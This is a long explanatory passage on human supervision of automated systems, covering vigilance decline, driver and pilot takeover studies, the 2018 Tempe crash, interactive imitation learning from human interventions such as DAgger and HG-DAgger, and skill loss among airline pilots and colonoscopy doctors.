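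Complacency and lapses of vigilance can both contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem, but they need different remedies. If a supervisor overlooks a half-turned screw after staring at a robot for an hour, the cause is probably the vigilance decrement, and a rest would help. If the supervisor overlooked it while filling in a form, because the robot had worked perfectly all week, a rest would change little. The supervisor would need fewer competing tasks or a reason to check the robot more often. A supervisor who looks up as soon as an alarm sounds but can't tell which screws the robot has already tightened needs a display that shows this.

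Accidents vary in the same way. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew, concentrating on a landing-gear light that had not come on, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. In a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots had selected the wrong unit for the descent, and the main display did not show which unit they had chosen. The plane came down far more steeply than they expected.

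In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tracked eye movements to try to separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of a long shift. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to the plane's altitude, speed, heading or flaps, the participants judged whether it had followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

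People responded slightly more slowly after longer waits, with a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits in the researchers' model. People's judgments were right about 90% of the time, however long they had waited or worked. But the researchers excluded changes that people did not respond to, so this figure does not show whether people missed more changes as time went on.

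After a long wait, people moved their eyes less often and rested them longer on each spot, whereas later in the session they blinked more often and for longer. A computer using such signs to predict whether someone was about to respond slowly or quickly was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Supervising a car

Many drivers now supervise a machine every day, in cars with partial automation, known as Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) reviewed 20 papers on drivers' vigilance in partly automated cars. Drivers generally reported a lower workload and less engagement after automated driving. In a simulator experiment with 184 people, engagement fell during the drive for everyone, but significantly more for those who used automation.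 In this kind of research, drivers using automation typically react to an emergency more slowly than people driving by hand, and more slowly the longer they have been driving.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only two of the papers tested people on real roads, one with 22 drivers for an hour and the other with 10 drivers for about 13 minutes. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one automated vehicle on real roads whose driver had to do something only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles per hour. An hour-long experiment is shorter than one typical interval, so emergencies in a simulator have to be far more common than they are on the road.

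The review also left out studies in which drivers did something else at the same time, such as using a phone. Leaving them out isolates the effect of having too little to do, but it also means the results describe people who are trying to follow the rules. Drivers are more likely to use a phone when the car is driving.

Takeover studies often measure how soon a driver looks at the road or touches the wheel or brake. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that these measures only weakly predict whether the takeover will be safe. A driver can grab the wheel quickly and then steer badly. An earlier attempt to classify drivers' control as good or bad in the first three seconds, using several physiological signals, scored only 64% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

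Sun and colleagues built a simulated driver with three human limits. It misjudges the distance to other cars, more so when they are further away. It treats objects that approach quickly as especially threatening. It also carries out each action late:

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = a_{t-t_d}$$

Here *a*^exec is what the car does at time *t*, and *t_d* is the delay between the driver's decision and the movement of the wheel or pedals. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 metres during a half-second delay.

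The system adjusts these limits to the real driver, based on what the driver has done since taking over. In tests with 41 people, this version predicted more of the dangerous takeovers than a version with fixed limits, and predicted them earlier. The estimated limits also changed in step with the drivers' eye movements. A car could use such predictions to help a driver who has taken over but is not yet in control, but it could not make them before the takeover.

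### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking at a mobile phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

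The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

This fits the pattern of the 1993 experiment, in which people neglected reliable automation when they had something else to do. But the operator was occupied with entertainment, while Parasuraman's participants had assigned tasks that they could not drop. Being paid to watch, with someone's life at stake, was not enough to keep this operator's eyes on the road, though we can't tell from a single crash how common such neglect is.

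### Does attention fall as much in real jobs?

Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. Experimenters force people to watch something dull that has no consequences, then record that they lose interest. Real work is often more varied, and a mistake may matter a great deal.

Some evidence supports Hancock. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people examined mammograms for signs of cancer, and their ability to detect them did not decline over time. In another experiment, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until spotting the signal had become automatic. After this training, the participants' performance stayed steady throughout the watch.

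By contrast, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which vigilance declined. Gouraud and colleagues report an analysis of pilots' incident reports to NASA. A failure of vigilance was probable in 77% of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. Something had already gone wrong in all these cases, so the figure does not show how often pilots' attention lapses on ordinary flights.

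The mammogram result may not apply to someone watching a robot work. A person reading mammograms has to examine and judge every image, while a robot's supervisor may have nothing to decide for hours. Reviewing recorded attempts one by one and marking each as a success or failure is closer to reading mammograms. A company may get more accurate labels from that kind of review than from the person who stood beside the robot, but none of these studies compared the two.

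The familiar curve, which falls steeply in the first half hour, is also an average, and few people's performance follows it closely. Breaks on a fixed schedule will therefore come too late for some people and interrupt others who are still alert.

### What helps, and by how much

Researchers have tested many remedies, mostly in the laboratory. The table gives the effects of some of them.

| Remedy | What happened |
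|---|---|
| Half an hour's rest after half an hour of watching | Performance recovered fully |
| A 30-second break every 5 minutes | Detection fell much less, and reactions slowed much less |
| Feedback on performance | The decline shrank or disappeared |
| Rewards during the watch | Performance improved briefly |
| More frequent signals | People detected a larger share of them, and did so faster |
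| Stronger signals from halfway through the watch | Detection improved for the rest of the session |
| The same signal by sight and sound | People did better than with either alone |
| Automation whose reliability varies | People noticed more of its failures after about 20 minutes |

People on Mackworth's schedule rest for as long as they watch, so a company would need two people to keep one robot under constant supervision. Stopping for 30 seconds every 5 minutes takes up only about a tenth of the time. In the experiment that tested these short breaks, people watched a pointer like Mackworth's while also pressing buttons in response to flashes of light, so the result may not apply to people who only watch.

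More frequent signals would help people watch machines that seldom fail, but the only safe way to provide them is to plant harmless faults. A company could mix recordings of known failures into the attempts that a supervisor checks. The company could then also measure what share of failures the supervisor catches and give feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But if people adjust their reporting to how often faults occur, the benefit of planted faults may fade once the planting stops.

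Rewards have also worked in cars. Chong and Baldwin describe a system that turned driving into a game and rewarded people for driving well. It delayed their fatigue, kept them steadier in their lane and made them less prone to accidents. But they were driving by hand, so the system could reward something they were doing all the time. Supervising well mostly means being ready to act, which is harder to observe and reward.

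Monitoring the supervisor can help with part of the problem. A camera can detect that someone is looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was, but it is much less useful when the person is looking at the road and thinking about something else. The best result of Ficarella and colleagues was 56% accuracy. If a detector with that accuracy made errors evenly across slow and fast responses, it would catch 56 of every 100 slow responses but also raise a false alarm before 44 of every 100 fast ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

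Another approach is to leave people more of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes experiments with intermediate levels of automation, which divide a task between person and machine to keep the person involved. This should reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, as it did for the people who kept more control in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The drawback is that the machine does less of the work its owner may have bought it to do.

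## What takeovers teach, and what late ones miss

When a robot learns from its supervisor's takeovers, a late or missing takeover affects the next policy as well as the current attempt. A late takeover may teach the policy to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. If the supervisor doesn't take over at all, the training process may treat the robot's actions as approved.

### DAgger step by step

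To show a policy how to recover from its own mistakes, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It works like this:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. They run this policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken in it.
4. The researchers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
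5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In the nut task, step 2 would produce pictures of a nut hanging crookedly from the gripper, and step 3 would pair them with movements that straighten it.

In a more general version, the expert controls the robot at some randomly chosen steps, and does so less often in each round. This keeps a bad early policy from filling the data with situations that later policies will never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that the simple version, in which the policy acts alone from the second round on, often works best.

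They proved that one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

*J* is again the expected total cost, *π_E* the demonstrator's policy and *T* the number of steps. *ε_N* is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all *N* rounds. The term *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. *O*(1) is an amount that does not grow with *T*.

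To get this result, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the policy acts first and the demonstrator finishes the task. Letting the policy act for one more step adds at most *u*, and only if it chooses a wrong action at that step. Letting it act for all *T* steps therefore adds at most *uTε*, which is *u* times the expected number of wrong actions.

For a 350-step task with an error rate of 0.1%, the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning allows a loss of 122.5 steps. If the demonstrator can undo any single mistake with a loss of five steps, the main term of DAgger's bound is only 5 × 350 × 0.001 = 1.75 steps. But if one wrong action can knock the nut off the table for good, the loss from a single mistake (*u*) can be as large as the length of the task (*T*), and DAgger's bound is no better than the quadratic one.

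The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. *Physical AI* points out that the guarantee also depends on how low the error can get in the situations the policy visits. If the expert's labels for a crooked nut are inconsistent, *ε_N* will be high no matter how many rounds the researchers run.

### Why it is hard to label without control

In the simple version of DAgger, the expert's actions never move the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes people's labels worse, because people need feedback to control a machine well. If a driver turns the wheel slightly while the policy is steering, the car does not respond, so the driver may turn further, and the label will show a sharper turn than the situation required.

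When the driver gets control at random moments, the car responds to the wheel only some of the time. This feels like a delay in the steering, and people change how they steer to compensate. Pilots who know that an automatic system is sharing control with them tend to overcorrect. Switching between two drivers can make a car unstable even if each would keep it steady alone.

People also find it difficult to judge the right action in a situation they would never have got into. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note that a supervisor may be unable to work out what the robot should do there without trying it.

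### Letting the supervisor decide

Kelly and colleagues' method, HG-DAgger, is **human-gated**, meaning that a human expert decides when to take control and when to return it. The expert watches the policy, takes over when it enters a situation they consider unsafe, and returns control after bringing it back to a safe one. The training data consists of the original demonstrations and the stretches in which the expert has control.

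Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car in one lane or the other about every 30 metres. They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 labelled examples, then collected about 10,000 more with each method. In simulation, policies trained by HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than those trained by DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds. The expert had control less of the time in those rounds, and the researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the steering was spoiling the labels.

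Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much.

*I3L* provides stronger evidence that corrections are worth collecting. It started with policies for eight tasks that succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Training with 100 extra demonstrations per task raised success by 32.7 percentage points, while training with 100 attempts in which an operator could take over raised it by 68.3. When a robot had to open a fridge and pick up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 40% to 30%, while corrections raised it to 90%.

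The operators had control for only part of each corrected attempt but had to watch all of it. In two simulated tasks, including the fridge task, a person chose when to intervene, but a program made the corrective movements. The results for those two tasks therefore show the value of corrections that are well timed and very steady.

Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. The equipment can add further delay. On the two-armed robot in I3L, touching a grip starts a takeover at once, but the system blends from the policy's commands to the operator's over two seconds to avoid a jolt.

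### Letting the robot ask

In a **robot-gated** method, the robot makes this decision, requesting help when it estimates that it needs it. The person can do something else in the meantime. An early example, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict when the policy's action would differ too much from the person's. Hoque and colleagues object that such a difference matters far less while the gripper is moving through empty space than while it is closing on an object.

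ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is novel or risky. It detects novelty by training five networks on different samples of the demonstrations and measuring how much their actions disagree. It treats a situation as risky when another network estimates a low chance of finishing the task. A situation can be risky even if it is familiar from the data, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg.

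The supervisor sets how often the system can signal for help, such as at 1% of steps. At that setting, it signals when novelty or risk is in the top 1% of what the policy has encountered so far. It returns control only when the policy's proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk has fallen below its usual level. This strict condition makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

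Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, much like the nut task. LazyDAgger, an earlier version of their approach, uses SafeDAgger's classifier but has a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. The averages for takeovers and human actions cover only successful training attempts.

| Method | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Training attempts that failed | Success of the final policy alone |
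|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 0 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger (robot decides) | 0.88 | 43.6 | 10 of 86 | 73% |
| LazyDAgger (robot decides) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 30 of 67 | 48% |
| SafeDAgger (robot decides) | 3.89 | 19.8 | 25 of 73 | 24% |

The supervisor who watched constantly prevented every failure. With the robot-gated methods, 12% to 45% of attempts failed even though a person was available to help, because the request for help did not come, came too late or ended too soon. But the supervisor had only one robot to watch, and might have missed some failures after several hours or with a policy that seldom failed.

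ThriftyDAgger led to the best final policy, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that its choice of when a human should take over was as informative as an expert's. However, it collected about 4,150 human actions in training, compared with 1,700 for HG-DAgger, so its policy may have been better only because it had more data. On a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods needed a similar number of human actions. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

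To compare the burden on the supervisor, Hoque and colleagues use

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where *C* is the number of takeovers in an attempt, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the number of actions in each takeover. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if a switch costs more than about 8 steps. It is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if a switch costs more than about 38. But the formula leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching, which is the main reason for letting the robot decide.

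### One supervisor, three robots

Watching takes more effort when several robots are running. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once on the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

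| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |

The robots placed 80% more rings with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger, although people gave them less attention. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once was difficult with HG-DAgger, and that SafeDAgger's constant interruptions were annoying.

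A robot's requests for help can be more useful than a person's own judgment when that person has too much to watch, but only if the requests are well chosen. SafeDAgger interrupted people nearly three times as often as ThriftyDAgger and led to a third as many rings. The experiment ran for only 350 steps per method, and the robots needed frequent help, so it does not test someone who receives one request an hour.

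### When no takeover counts as approval

HG-DAgger does not train on what the policy did while nobody intervened, which wastes most of the recording if the policy is good. Spencer and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) to use that part as well. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), EIL treats situations in which nobody intervenes as good and reinforces them. It treats situations as bad from shortly before a takeover, since people need time to react, until shortly before the person returns control.

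This gives the learner feedback on every moment without extra work for the supervisor. But it assumes that the supervisor noticed each mistake, objected to it and reacted within the short period EIL allows. The same paper warns that learning from takeovers works well only if people intervene consistently, so it borrows EIL's way of sorting situations but not its learning method. *MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods for weighting periods without takeovers by rule of thumb, without modelling why the person held back. It models how takeovers come about and how satisfied the person is.

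I3L's simulated tasks show how much this choice can matter. In one approach, researchers trained on everything they had recorded, including the policy's own movements before and between takeovers. In another, they followed HG-DAgger and kept only the demonstrations and corrections. They collected a separate set of 100 corrected attempts for each approach over four rounds.

| Training data | Fridge and radio | Picking up strawberries |
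|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Everything recorded | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Demonstrations and corrections only | 90.0% | 92.8% |

Training on the policy's own movements did almost no harm on the fridge task, but on the strawberry task it produced a policy far worse than the one the researchers had started with. They believe the policy learned its own poor behaviour, though they did not trace which movements were responsible. Only the fridge policy had started from a large pretrained model, so the model may explain the difference in results as much as the task does.

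A third approach, SIRIUS, discarded the half-second before each takeover and gave corrections half the weight in training. Its 78.8% on the strawberry task suggests that much of the harm can be avoided, but it reached only 71.6% on the fridge task.

### Measuring a late takeover

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what happens when supervisors react late. They assume that a supervisor assigns a cost *c** to each action *a* in situation *s*, adds up the costs over the last *w* steps, and takes over at time *t* when

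$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

The threshold *α* is the amount of accumulated error that the supervisor tolerates before taking over. Someone who is distracted or trusts the policy has a higher threshold than someone who is attentive. **Intervention delay** here is measured in accumulated error rather than seconds, so a single serious mistake can still trigger an immediate takeover.

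Suppose a car is drifting towards the edge of the road and incurs a penalty of 0.1 at each step. The supervisor takes over when the total penalty for the current step and the previous 30 exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the supervisor takes over at the 11th step, and if it is 3, at the 31st. If it is 4, the supervisor never takes over unless the drift gets worse, because the penalties for 31 steps add up to only 3.1.

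In Zhu and colleagues' example, the supervisor waits until the car is about to hit a tree. The correction then shows the policy how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road, so the car will drift off again and someone will have to take over.

But late takeovers also start from a wider range of bad situations, which can make a policy more robust. To find out which effect is stronger, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came.

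| Average delay | Reward | Rate of early termination, relative to low delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 1 |
| Average | 3,714 | 2.0 |
| High | 3,343 | 3.1 |

A high delay in the supervisor's corrections reduced the policy's reward by a fifth. The supervisor was a program, because a humanoid body is too hard for people to control this way. That let the researchers set the delay precisely and keep the quality of the corrections constant, so the loss came from timing. A tired human supervisor may correct badly as well as slowly, which this experiment did not test.

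### Learning from the delay itself

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks supervisors how late they were. People are poor at giving exact numbers, so they choose one of four levels:

1. The policy had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail unless someone acted immediately.
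4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

The method compares the accumulated error in short stretches of driving. If a level-3 supervisor took over at the end of one stretch, its error was above the level-3 threshold. If a level-2 supervisor let another stretch pass, its error was below the lower level-2 threshold, so the first stretch must have been worse. The comparison is inconclusive when the takeover came at the lower level, because a stretch with a takeover at level 1 may have been better than one that a level-3 supervisor let pass.

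A network learns from many such comparisons to estimate the cost of each action, using the same kind of formula as T-REX. It also trains on expert actions with random noise added, with the size of the noise as the target cost. The researchers then train the policy to match the supervisor wherever the supervisor acted, and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere. The policy can therefore learn from the steps before a late takeover, even though nobody demonstrated what to do in them.

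The researchers tested LfDI with human supervisors in a driving simulator. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Test | EIL | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance travelled (simulator units) | 130 | 510 | 928 |
| Highway: runs that ended early | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout: runs completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: runs that ended early | 30% | 36% | 24% |
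| Intersection: runs completed | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection: runs that ended early | 44% | 45% | 40% |

The gain was large on the highway, where people had taken over more than 2,200 times, and small at the intersection, where other cars often crashed and blocked the road. LfDI also had runs without a supervisor, in which every crash was automatically counted as level 4. Without these unsupervised runs, it still travelled 833 units on the highway, but half its runs ended early.

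The method depends on supervisors answering honestly about delay. The researchers had given supervisors a target level for each run, which rose as the policy improved. When they used these targets as labels instead of the supervisors' answers, the distance fell from 928 to 706 units, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. Even rough labels were better than none, but a supervisor who doesn't want to admit to looking away could badly damage the data.

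The supervisors were late partly on purpose, because of the rising target. But Zhu and colleagues also observed delays that nobody had asked for. Sometimes people failed to react in time. Other times they noticed a mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

### Why the approval assumption failed on the highway

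The EIL policy was the fastest on the highway, but it ended every run early. Zhu and colleagues explain that supervisors had let many mistakes continue for a while before taking over, and EIL counted the early part of those mistakes as good driving. It therefore learned too low a cost for risky behaviour, so the policy took risks.

Counting a longer period before each takeover as bad did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 5 steps and 30 steps. A short period leaves the start of a slow mistake among the good examples, while a long one also marks harmless driving before the mistake as bad. They settled on treating only the steps outside the 30-step period as good, and that version failed.

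Treating a supervisor's silence as approval did less harm at the roundabout, where EIL completed as many runs as HG-DAgger and ended fewer early. So the assumption can work when supervisors react soon enough, but the recordings alone do not show whether they did.

### People who step in early, late or never

Supervisors also differ in how readily they take over. The table shows the share of time that each of the three operators in I3L's mug-hanging study had control, counting all attempts up to the given round.

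| Operator | After the first round | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

In the first round, B's share of time in control was about twice that of the others. B may have stepped in at smaller mistakes, needed longer to correct them or had a worse run of attempts. The totals also don't show how much B changed. If all rounds lasted equally long, B had control for only about 13% of the time in the second and third rounds, compared with 10% for A and 14% for C.

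Each operator's corrections trained a separate policy, so the later figures depend on the policy as well as the operator. Three operators are also too few to show how experience affects the decision to take over.

Some people never take over. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) built an animated character that listens to people talk about their lives and responds with short comments and questions. A remote operator could take over and speak through it. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to do so whenever they felt the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than one without an operator.

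Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators had not yet got used to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when to step in. They did not test these explanations. The concern about rudeness may not apply to robot arms, but unfamiliarity and uncertainty could affect a new supervisor of any machine. If EIL were trained on such a supervisor's recordings, every failed conversation they did not interrupt would count as a good one.

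The researchers then had the system prompt the operator with a message when the user had been silent for more than four seconds, had given two very short replies in a row, or had received a run of bland responses. The median was now 4.5 takeovers per eight-minute conversation, and the operator spoke for only about three seconds each time. Users rated this version significantly higher than the automatic one for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness or timing.

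The experiment suggests that a few seconds of help at the right moment can improve a conversation, and that people left to choose the moment themselves may not provide it. It doesn't prove that prompts overcome reluctance to take over, because a single operator who knew the experiment's purpose handled all 20 conversations and was allowed to take over only when prompted.

### Which failures reach the training data

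A dataset of takeovers contains only some of the policy's failures. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a supervisor by a function *φ*(*s*, *a*), the probability of intervening when the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. How often a takeover begins in a given situation then depends on how often the policy gets into that situation, multiplied by how likely the supervisor is to react to it.

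Suppose that in 1,000 attempts a robot drops a part 40 times and leaves a screw loose 40 times. Its supervisor takes over for 90% of the drops, which are obvious, and 20% of the loose screws. The training data then contains 36 corrections for drops and 8 for loose screws, although the robot made both mistakes equally often. If the training method treats the absence of a takeover as approval, it also counts 32 loose screws and 4 drops as good work.

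Fear can instead make supervisors take over too readily. If a supervisor takes over whenever the robot reaches near a glass, the data will contain many corrections around glasses, some for mistakes the policy would not have made.

People also can't demonstrate a correction they can't perform themselves. *RLIF* (2023) points out that someone may be much better at judging when a robot is going wrong than at controlling it. They can stop the robot, but their takeover makes a poor example. A method can still use their judgment if it learns from the fact that they intervened, and not only from the movements that followed. With a machine as hard to control as the simulated humanoid, people may supply only the decision to stop.

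In robot-gated methods, the system rather than the person decides when to hand over control. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) notes that several of these methods assume a person is needed wherever the policy's networks disagree. But if most of the demonstrations contain the same bad habit, the networks will agree on it, and the system will not hand over control. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate covers some of these cases, but it depends on a reliable success signal. If earlier records list half-turned screws as successes, the estimated risk of leaving another screw half-turned will be low.

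A supervisor and a robot's own estimates can therefore miss some of the same failures, especially when both rely on the same camera picture. A company can find missed failures by examining a random sample of attempts in which nobody took over. In the screw example, 100 such attempts would contain about four failures, nearly all of them loose screws.

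## Skill loss when automation does the work

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to correct it by hand. Someone who once did the task every day but now only watches a machine do it may no longer do it as well. **Skill loss** is a decline in a person's unaided performance after automation takes over a task and they stop practicing it.

### The operator kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. These tasks usually include taking over when the automatic system fails, but the operator no longer gets the everyday practice that would prepare them to do so.

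Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal running. An expert who is out of practice may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

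People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people understand and remember little of what they never apply. Many supervisors in 1983 could still draw on their experience of running their plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

### Which skills fade first

A person who takes over from the robot needs hand control, knowledge and judgement. On the nut task, hand control means lowering the nut without jamming it. Knowledge includes how the gripper works and the order of the steps. Judgement means deciding whether to straighten a crooked nut or put it down and start again.

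In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, report that these pilots could still scan their instruments and work the controls surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the plane's position and recognising abnormal situations. These tests combined knowledge with judgement, so they don't show which of the two fades faster.

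Casner told Inside Science that people learn hand-eye skills by repetition and tend to keep them, as with tying shoes or riding a bike. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

Aviation rules reflect the same difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as they carry no passengers. They may fly by instruments, which demands more thought, only if the gap is no more than six months.

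### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots today fly often, but automatic systems do much of the work. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two ever did so without the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make.

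The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on and 15% with both the autopilot and the flight director off, though this difference could be due to chance. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Combining manual and automatic control may therefore have caused more trouble than a loss of handling skill did.

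The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the plane along it. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do in training but none had practised recently.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
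| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The others went wrong when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read out an instruction to descend and then failed to carry it out. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to use the beacons, so forgotten equipment procedures do not explain the errors. In this experiment, the pilots' judgement was clearly weaker than their hand control or knowledge of the equipment.

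Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the altimeter against the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed display was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half the pilots triggered it four or more times.

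Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

The researchers also asked the pilots at regular intervals what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of the answers when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have lost the habit of following the route while the computer flew it. But the pilots could also have made errors because their attention drifted during the test itself, not because they had lost any skill.

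The experiment had no earlier test of the pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising. Some of the pilots may never have been very good at navigating by beacon. The contrast between hand control and judgement is easier to trust because both were measured in the same pilots, and because the 1971 experiment, which did test for forgetting, found a similar contrast.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

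Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

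The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

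A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that AI caused the detection rate to fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no loss of skill.

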